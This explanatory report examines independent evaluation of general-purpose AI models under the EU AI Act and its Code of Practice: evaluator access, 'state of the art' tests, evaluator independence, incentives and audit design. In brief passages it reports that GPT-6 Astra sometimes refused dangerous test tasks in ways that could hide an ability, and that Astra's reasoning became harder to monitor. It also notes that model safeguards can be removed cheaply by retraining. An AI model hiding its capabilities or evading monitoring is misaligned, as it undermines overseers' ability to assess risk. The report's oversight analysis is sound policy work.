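After releasing a model, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Access includes chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering), where available. Signatories may not train on these tests without permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. They can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

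These protections allow researchers to run tests that the company didn't plan, as West Virginia University's researchers did when they tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. But the provider still sets the selection criteria, and the public is already using the model by the time the researchers start.

Signatories need outside security reviews only if their "internal expertise is inadequate", which a company without enough expertise may not recognise. The final Code also lets each provider define its own security goal, as long as the goal covers certain kinds of attacker, including insiders. The third draft would have required providers to meet at least SL3, a standard published by the research organisation RAND, or an equivalent. An outside reviewer can now check only whether a company meets the goal it set. In November 2025, one company's safety framework required regular third-party security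 audits for highly capable models, while others didn't mention audits, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

Commitment 8 requires providers to assign four responsibilities within their own organisation: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that the whole process is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an interpretive report of 28 October, concentrates on this division because it needed the most clarification. The report interprets the wording using its ordinary meaning, related law and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist.

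Internal assurance isn't independent verification, even if a company follows the checklist fully. The person in charge may be the head of internal audit, who works for the provider and reports to its board, which ISO/IEC would call a first-party check. It concerns the adequacy of the company's risk process, so it may not establish whether a particular claim about a model is true. If the company also hires an outside auditor, those findings go to the board too, and Commitment 8 doesn't require the board to pass them on. Warnings can then stay inside the company, as those of Boeing's engineers did before the 737 MAX crashes.

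Internal assurance can still catch errors early and create records for outsiders to examine later. The Code also gives the company's risk monitors some independence from its commercial side by barring the executive in charge of them from also running research or product development.

### How the requirement changed

The Code took eleven months to write. Thirteen experts led the work, and more than 1,000 people took part, according to interface, a European think tank. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

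The Decoder reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft named the AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible testers and suggested they might also review the provider's own evidence. The Decoder noted that the AI Act itself did not provide for such outside audits.

By March 2025, the draft code had a separate commitment on outside assessment. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before release, unless a model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that this draft narrowed third-party evaluations and included a grace period until November 2025.

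The final text of July 2025 moved the requirement into an appendix, but signatories are still committed to it. More importantly, the requirement now covers only model evaluations. The third draft's term, "systemic risk assessment", includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable in the final Code. If it meant the same in the draft, outsiders would have examined the argument that leads from the test results to the release. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by examining this kind of argument.

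Technology trade bodies had called the external risk assessments in the third draft "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, industry comments filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected more generally that parts of the draft were inflexible, went beyond the AI Act or came before the "ecosystem" was ready for them. It warned that such provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without a clear benefit.

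Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed external evaluation. It argued that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise and give people more reason to trust that the results are objective. Much of the draft also appeared to match what companies already said they did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a University of Oxford study, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the draft's safety measures. These passages don't show that the companies followed their policies, or that outside assessment was among the measures with wide support.

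The objection that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, because the Act's preamble accepts internal testing, though providers don't have to sign the Code. The shortage of qualified evaluators was a stronger objection, which the Code addresses with an exception for providers that search for one and fail to find one. The exception for similarly safe models also reduces the burden. Both exceptions make the requirement more practical but rely more on the provider's judgement.

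### Who has signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has accepted Appendix 3.5 but must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Many of the signatures have little bearing on outside evaluation, since the chapter's chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk.

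Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Code's list of signatories. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation.

Companies that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must report their measures to the AI Office and are expected to explain how these satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to test their models. A non-signatory that used only its own testers would therefore have to explain this difference from the Code, which gives the Code some influence over companies that rejected it.

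For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. It promised to treat them as acting in good faith even if they couldn't carry out every measure immediately. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but an updated version applies only to companies that sign it.

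### What providers did in 2026

Providers send their full Model Reports to the AI Office, so the public evidence about outside evaluation is patchy. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI described in July 2026 how its safety work aligns with the Code. OpenAI's description is a provider attestation and needs checking like any other.

The results that evaluators publish themselves are more informative. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI's test lasted four days, far less than the 20 business days in the Code, but the Code's figure includes designing the test, and AISI had already spent months building its cyber range. Both evaluators tested for cyber risk, so their results can't show whether OpenAI had outsiders test for the other three risks that every signatory must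 consider.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report went deeper into the company's reasoning than Appendix 3.5 requires. But the Code requires outside evaluation before a model goes on sale, and METR published its review in May, when Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, whereas under the Code's rules on Model Reports, evaluators are meant to keep control over publishing their findings. A company that publicly cites an outside review, even a thorough one, therefore hasn't necessarily met the requirement in Appendix 3.5.

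## What "state of the art" means and who defines it

Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice prescribes the tests that a provider or an outside evaluator must run. Article 55 asks for evaluations that use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and the Code repeats "state of the art" in several of its most important rules. A provider that relied on outdated methods could therefore break the law even if independent evaluators ran the tests. Nobody has yet settled which methods qualify, so for now the provider decides first and the AI Office can disagree later.

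### Why the law names no test

A test written into law would soon be out of date. If the Act had named AISI's Zero Energy range as its test for cyber risk, for example, both Astra models would already have beaten it, and regulators would learn little from testing their successors. Contamination also makes tests less useful over time. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) warned that standards for testing general-purpose models could even do harm if nobody kept adapting them.

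The phrase "state of the art" avoids this problem because the standard it sets rises as the field advances, without any change to the legal text. But a provider can't look up what the phrase requires today. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect.

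The word "standardised" in Article 55 makes this harder. A protocol becomes standardised when many people agree to use it, and they have had the least time to agree on the newest methods. An evaluator may have to choose between an established test that is too easy for the best models and a newer one that nobody else has tried.

### Common practice, best practice and harmonised standards

The Code's glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

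| Term | Meaning | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice | What most providers do | Providers |
| Best practice | What providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks | Providers |
| State of the art | The forefront, beyond best practice | Disputed |
| Harmonised standard | A European technical standard that the Commission has requested | Standards bodies write it; the Commission reviews it |

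Suppose that most providers give a model 10 million tokens per attempt in a hacking test, although they accept that 50 million would be better. A government institute then shows that models' performance keeps improving up to 100 million. Common practice is 10 million, best practice is 50 million, and the state of the art is at least 100 million.

The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to elicit a model's abilities and test its safeguards. Many of its other rules require only "appropriate" measures, which can include best practice. But the Code's preamble says that appropriate measures will often have to reach the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories must also record why they chose a particular method and show that record to the AI Office on request.

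According to the European Commission, only a harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of conformity. The standards now being prepared also have a different target, because they cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. When the Commission requested them, it noted that the Act refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" for these systems. "Generally acknowledged" suggests methods that most experts already accept, which is probably less demanding than the forefront.

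### The circularity problem

If the legal standard is whatever the leading providers do, the AI Office judges those providers by a standard they set themselves. The Code defines best practice this way, so if every provider tested for harmful manipulation with the same short quiz and accepted it as the best method available, the quiz would be best practice even if it revealed very little.

This could happen without providers conspiring. A company that published a better but more expensive test might raise the legal standard for itself as well as its competitors, so it has a reason not to publish it. Providers also do much of the most advanced work themselves.

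Eder and colleagues reply that the state of the art must, by definition, go beyond what providers accept, so providers' acceptance can't establish it. Anyone can advance it with good evidence, such as peer-reviewed research or an independently reproduced result. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the memo, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. Her support makes this reading more credible as an account of what the drafters meant, though it doesn't bind the Commission or the courts.

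AISI's work on Zero Energy shows how outsiders could raise the standard. A provider that still tested its models only on ranges with planted weaknesses would now struggle to call its method state of the art. The European Commission can also borrow from other safety-critical industries, as it did in its October report on risk responsibility.

One rule in the Code avoids this circularity by requiring Signatories to at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers who might misuse the model. If attackers can retrain a model so that it stops refusing, evaluators who only reword their prompts don't meet this standard, even if every other provider does the same.

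Outsiders can propose better methods, but someone has to decide which ones providers must adopt. Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to decide, with help from the scientific panel. A method would have to be technically feasible, proportionate in its cost and open to independent scrutiny. In its summary of the memo, The Future Society (2026) also recommends a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Signatories already hear about such measures through a taskforce, but a register would inform outside researchers too.

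This process would reduce the circularity but not eliminate it. Providers know best whether a method is feasible inside their own systems and what it costs, so a company could resist a demanding test by claiming it would take too long. The AI Office would then need an outside evaluator's experience, or a trial of its own, to check the claim.

The process is still a proposal. The chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter had asked for something similar in a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*: continuing guidance from the AI Office and, in rare cases, emergency updates to the Code. Without such guidance, a company might first learn during an investigation that the Office considers its methods outdated. The Commission would also find it harder to prove negligence if nobody had told providers what to expect.

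### Four qualities of a good evaluation

Outside researchers appear to have influenced the Code already. In 2024 Paskov and colleagues proposed four qualities that evaluation standards should promote. The first was internal validity, which means that a result is true in the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. They cited an experiment in which a model's results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied noticeably over ten runs, so an evaluator who ran the test once could easily mistake luck for ability.

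A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but people who download the model can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. Paskov and colleagues concluded that Meta's result was a poor guide to the real risk.

Reproducibility requires other teams to have the same data, code and conditions, including the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Portability means that different institutions can run the same evaluation, without rebuilding it, on their own equipment. AISI's Inspect software helps with this by giving evaluators a common way to run and score tests.

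The Code adopted the first three qualities as requirements, with definitions that follow the 2024 paper closely, in places almost word for word. It left out portability, although it mentions public tools as one way to show that a result is reproducible. This is a gap because the AI Act lets providers, the AI Office and experts appointed by the Commission all run evaluations. A test that runs only on the provider's infrastructure may be reproducible in principle, but outsiders would need the provider's help every time they wanted to run it.

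Paskov and colleagues also wanted a permanent taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date, and suggested placing it within either the scientific panel or the Advisory Forum, a body that advises the Commission. None of the Code's ten commitments creates such a taskforce, but both bodies are now operating. The forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, one from a civil society group and one from an AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). At the same meeting, the AI Office presented a review of recent AI capabilities and incidents, the sort of information such a taskforce would need.

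### What the international institutes have agreed

In July 2026, the international network of government evaluators, which includes the EU, published its first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is the closest thing to an official description of good testing. It builds on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and is meant for third-party evaluators.

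The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives its most specific advice on elicitation. Evaluators often try many prompts to find the one that brings out a model's best performance. The network's members recommend doing this on one set of questions and measuring the final result on another. They suggest using two to five questions for first experiments, then typically 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. They call using the same questions for both tuning and testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

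Picking the best score from many prompts can overstate a model's success rate. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average by luck. On new questions, that prompt's expected score would be 50%.

Splitting the questions makes the final measurement less precise. If an evaluator reserves 50 of a test's 200 questions for it, the margin of error at a score of 50% is about 14 points either way, compared with 7 for the full set. The network's members acknowledge that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

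The guidance also says that evaluators should keep full logs and compare an AI grader's marks with human judgements on a sample of answers. Although the guidance isn't legally binding, a provider that discarded its logs would find it hard to argue that its evaluation was state of the art.

The guidance's main weakness is its narrow scope. It covers automated tests that evaluators take from others, mainly tests of ability, but not how to build new tests or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, of how much it helps a human user, and of how it performs as an agent (working through a long task with software tools). AISI's Zero Energy test and OpenAI's jailbreak tests and honeypots fall outside its scope, although much of the advice would still apply to them. The network plans to work on agents next.

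### Benchmarks are better for some risks than others

The state of the art also varies between risks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a review written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, found that cyber tests were fairly mature, while tests for harmful manipulation were at an early stage. Many of the 144 safety evaluations covered by one survey had a very narrow focus, and many contained questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

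Vanschoren's study is mainly about how to decide which models pose systemic risk, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. It recommends cheap tests for most models and expensive ones for those that reach a capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields. It also calls for more standardisation and for human experts to attack the models, since skilled adversaries can get around a fixed benchmark.

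A provider can meet the state of the art and still have weak evidence of safety. If the best available test for manipulation is poor, running it may satisfy Article 55 without showing that the model is safe. The Code's preamble partly addresses this by invoking the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a full assessment. The Commission can also bring experts together to improve the tests, and it plans a workshop for January 2027.

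### Harmonised standards don't yet cover general-purpose models

European standards bodies have made progress on standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. The Commission asked them to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight, but none concerns how to evaluate a general-purpose model for systemic risk.

The main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. After the work fell behind schedule, they adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a draft to skip its final formal vote if it had passed the vote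 that follows public consultation.

The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which sets out how organisations that provide AI systems should manage quality. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (30 July 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision in the EU's Official Journal. A provider could follow the standard carefully and still run a poor test for cyber risk, because the standard concerns how a company organises its work.

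The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fill the gap either. It helps organisations set up a management system for AI, but the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead. The Code still lets signatories rely on international standards where these cover its rules. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, deals more with the conditions for independent work than with the science of testing.

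A European standard for testing general-purpose models may be some way off. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed every new proposal not directly linked to the Commission's existing request. The pause was to last until the public consultation on the requested standards was complete. Concentrating on overdue work was sensible, but it left no room for a standard on evaluations under Article 55.

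Even a finished standard wouldn't necessarily solve the circularity problem. JTC 21 includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, but only participants can see its minutes and list of participants. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of a draft came from companies that will have to follow it. After a complaint about this secrecy, the European Ombudsman called the issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

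### Making providers disclose their choices

Better standards can't settle every question in an evaluation, because some depend on values. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that providers disclose the value choices they make, including what they count as safe and when they stop testing. The AI Office would publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life where such choices arise. Providers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide.

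In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, which can hide an ability, and OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. If a model solved 40 of 100 tasks, refused 30 and failed 30, it would score 70% under this rule, but 40% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's rule is the more cautious one in a test for dangerous abilities, and the company disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that OpenAI presented the rule like any other technical detail, although it reflects a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

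OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment. Researchers could measure how much less reliable the monitoring had become, but they could not determine by measurement how much loss was acceptable.

The proposal's main strength is that it would make providers comparable. Under the Code, providers are already expected to justify their criteria for accepting risks, but they largely decide how much to explain. With a common list, the AI Office could ask every company the same questions and notice when one left an answer blank. The work could also start soon, since Martino Lena's examples all come from public information.

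But disclosure alone wouldn't make the choices good, since a provider could openly adopt a lax rule and still comply. Companies might also treat the list as complete and not disclose choices that the AI Office hadn't thought of. Martino Lena suggests that the Office could look for providers whose choices differ from the rest, but this could bring back the circularity problem. The outlier might be the most careful company, and the comparison wouldn't reveal a bad choice that every provider made.

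A disclosed choice is still a provider attestation until somebody checks it, so the proposal would be most useful for rules that leave a trace in the logs, such as when to stop testing.

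## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent to the extent that the provider can't influence its findings or what it publishes. Even a separate company with its own staff can lose its largest customer by writing an unfavourable report. How far readers can rely on an evaluator's check of a provider's tests and choices therefore depends partly on what the evaluator stands to lose.

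### Four kinds of independence

The EU's AI Office wants outside evaluators to be free from a provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a summary published in October 2026. Editorial independence, or the evaluator's control over its report, is worth treating separately, because a provider with no influence over the tests might still be able to keep the results secret.

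| Kind | An evaluator has it if | How a provider could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Its income doesn't depend on what it finds | Hinting at future contracts |
| Managerial | The provider has no say over its owners, managers or staff | Taking a seat on its board |
| Operational | It chooses its own tests and can carry them out properly | Narrowing the scope or restricting access |
| Editorial | It decides what to conclude and whether to publish | Keeping a veto over publication |

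An evaluator can depend financially on a company through work other than the evaluation. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab's critique of New York's AI safety law, gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it. A harsh audit would have put both sources of income at risk.

Consulting can also leave evaluators judging their own work, much as providers do when they assess their own safety. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assurance, warns in the opinion piece *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator who helped design a company's safety controls may not be objective about them.

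Managerial independence can fail even in a government agency, as it did when FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. METR lacked full editorial independence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Readers cannot know whether other companies have blocked such reviews.

Operational independence is especially hard to achieve in AI because the provider controls the model and often the machines that run it. An evaluator may also have independent methods but little other independence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits of outside assessment. An evaluator that designs its own test has methodological independence even if the provider supplies most of its funding.

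### Independence and competence

An independent evaluator can still be bad at the job. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that evaluators often have a limited view of how a model reaches its answers. An honest evaluator who is poor at eliciting a model's capabilities may report that a dangerous model is harmless.

Suppose a skilled firm finds 90% of serious faults but hides half of them to please its clients, while an honest but inexperienced firm finds only 30% and reports them all. The skilled firm still reports more of the serious faults (45%), but its reports may be more dangerous to rely on if it hides the worst ones. A regulator would choose the inexperienced firm if it checked only for independence, and the firm that hides faults if it checked only for skill.

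Independence and expertise can conflict. Many of the people who know most about leading models have worked for the companies that make them, so a strict ban on past ties would exclude some of the best evaluators. Different parts of an assessment also need different skills. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence.

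### What an adverse report costs the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator expects to earn €2 million in future fees from a provider, but its tests go badly for the provider. The evaluator thinks an adverse report would carry a 50% risk of losing those fees, so honesty has an expected cost of €1 million. A falsely favourable report would have a 5% chance of being caught, with a penalty of €10 million, so lying has an expected cost of €0.5 million. An evaluator that cared only about money would therefore lie.

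If the chance of detection rose to 15%, lying would cost €1.5 million on average and honesty would be cheaper. In general, honesty is cheaper when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the chance of losing the fees times their value. In this example, the break-even chance of detection is 10%.

| Situation | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of a false report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
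| Original example | €1 million | €0.5 million | False report |
| Detection rises to 15% | €1 million | €1.5 million | Honesty |
| Risk of losing the fees falls to 20% | €0.4 million | €0.5 million | Honesty |
| Evaluator can pay only €3 million | €1 million | €0.15 million | False report |

The last row matters because many evaluators are small. A firm that would go bankrupt after paying €3 million can't lose the full amount of a €10 million fine, so honesty would be more profitable for it only if the detection rate were above 33%. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as relatively small and vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they evaluate.

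Real evaluators also care about their reputations and about doing honest work, so the example doesn't show that they lie. But an evaluator can usually please a client without lying outright. It can stop testing early, leave an awkward question out of the scope or describe a serious fault as moderate. These choices are much harder to detect than an invented number, and the evaluator may not notice its own bias. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.

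### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether changing these incentives would change what auditors reported. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. The plants hired and paid their own auditors. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

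These safeguards had not worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the researchers found to be subject to the audit rule. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old one. The new system changed four things:

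1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit (about $900), whatever they reported.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" might happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

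Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to back-check plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

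The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some plants never submitted an audit, which could have distorted the comparison, but an analysis that adjusted for this still found a drop of about two-thirds. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the client hadn't chosen and paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

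The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the reduction also depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings shrank it to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap.

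The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was slightly over. More accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants that expected someone to act on them.

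The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped just when the bonus began, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could simply keep the higher pay without improving their work, and back-checks alone would leave them with a reason to seem lenient so that plants would rehire them.

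### What carries over to AI

The finding most relevant to AI is that the same audit firm reported differently depending on who chose and paid it. This weakens the argument that a provider only needs to hire reputable evaluators. Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in all third-party audit markets, although they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

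AI evaluators can't copy the back-checks exactly. In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. Two honest evaluators of an AI model may disagree because they used different prompts, or by chance. If a model succeeds half the time and each evaluator gives it ten attempts, their success counts will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Penalizing every discrepancy would punish honest evaluators, so a fair scheme would average over many tests, as the Gujarat bonus did.

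Rerunning part of an AI test to check the reported results could be cheap in some cases. Rerunning three of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts at AISI's hardest cyber range would cost about $500, based on the median cost per attempt. Such checks would be much more reliable at catching invented scores than at revealing that a test was badly chosen.

Random assignment is harder to copy in AI. In its first year the Gujarat study involved 42 audit firms that did similar work, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. AI has few evaluators with the skills to test a leading model for a particular risk, and an expert on pathogens can't replace an expert on cyberattacks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and these would suit AI. An evaluator with a fixed three-year appointment would also have less to fear from writing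 one unfavorable report.

The experiment also had a regulator that could shut a plant down. An accurate report on an AI model may change little if only the provider's managers read it. Gujarat's auditors were often inventing data, which nobody has shown to be common among AI evaluators. If AI evaluators' problem is mainly narrow scope and gentle wording, back-checks would catch less of it, and an 80% improvement would be too much to expect.

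Cost is a weaker objection. The researchers tentatively estimate that their reform has a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI, but rechecking a sample of tests should cost far less than repeating a whole evaluation.

### How to tell which evaluators qualify

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must generally have independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release. The AI Office proposed requirements for these evaluators at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by evaluation experts from 19 organisations. It wants evaluators to be free from the provider's influence, have expertise in the particular risk, and be skilled at evaluating models. It also wants to develop a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and to publish at least parts of that system.

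According to the European Commission's summary, participants gave the proposal positive feedback but also raised questions and concerns. They asked for clearer explanations of the scoring and suggested criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office describes its position as provisional. Its summary links outside evaluation to Article 55 of the AI Act as well as to the Code, which suggests that the Office may expect some outside testing from companies that haven't signed the Code.

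If the Office averaged the scores, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence would tie with one that scored 6 for both. Requiring a minimum score for each would prevent an evaluator from making up for conflicts of interest with skill. But if the minimum were too high, very few evaluators would pass, and providers could use the Code's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

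Financial independence is especially hard to score. A limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one provider would be easy to check, but a new firm with a single client would fail it. A large audit firm would pass, although it might hope to sell the same client tax advice worth far more than the evaluation. A useful score would also have to count likely future business.

The scoring would cover evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded two other groups from the workshop's scope: the AI Act's scientific panel and experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model. Different rules apply to both groups.

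The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Conditions on a particular evaluation can catch problems that a general score for the evaluator would miss, since an evaluator may be independent of one provider and deeply involved with another. A shared standard also helps small evaluators negotiate, because an evaluator can more easily refuse a provider's demand for a veto over publication if its competitors would refuse too.

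AEF-1 can't remove the financial pressure on evaluators to compromise. Evaluators have an interest in keeping the standard achievable for themselves, and a provider can look for an evaluator that doesn't follow it. The standard would be more effective if a regulator required it or if customers ignored evaluations that didn't meet it.

### Who should choose and pay

Existing audit practice doesn't require the audited company to commission the check. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by an AI audit firm, explains that under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, a regulator or another third party can do so instead. The main options have different weaknesses:

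| Arrangement | Main advantage | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| The provider hires the evaluator | Quick to arrange, and the provider cooperates | Adverse findings endanger future fees |
| A regulator assigns the evaluator | The provider can't shop for leniency | The regulator may choose badly or from too small a pool |
| The provider hires a licensed verifier | Private expertise under some public control | Verifiers may compete to be lenient |
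| An insurer assesses the risk | It loses its own money if it is wrong | It pays only a small part of a catastrophe |
| A public institute tests the model | It doesn't need the provider's fees | Political pressure and limited capacity |

#### Hired by the provider

The easiest arrangement to set up is for the provider to hire the evaluator, since the provider knows the technical problem and has agreed to cooperate. An evaluator that wants work from other customers must also protect its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in markets with only a few large auditors, but add that recent American history shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

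Schwab would require developers to use assessors accredited by an independent body after a transitional period of perhaps 18 months. This would raise the standard of competence and exclude obvious conflicts of interest, but accreditation alone would still let developers choose which accredited assessor to pay.

#### Assigned by a regulator

If a regulator assigns evaluators, providers can no longer choose their own. A levy on all providers could supply the money, like the central fund in Gujarat. This is the only one of these arrangements supported by a large randomised experiment. However, the regulator must know who is competent, match specialists to risks and resist lobbying. An official who keeps assigning the same friendly firm would recreate the problem. There may also be only three evaluators qualified for a given risk, in which case assignment would do little to prevent a long and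 comfortable relationship between evaluator and provider.

#### Licensed private verifiers

In the best-known American proposals, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance". Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI models than developers do and can't update fixed rules fast enough, and that competing private verifiers could develop better methods and keep them current.

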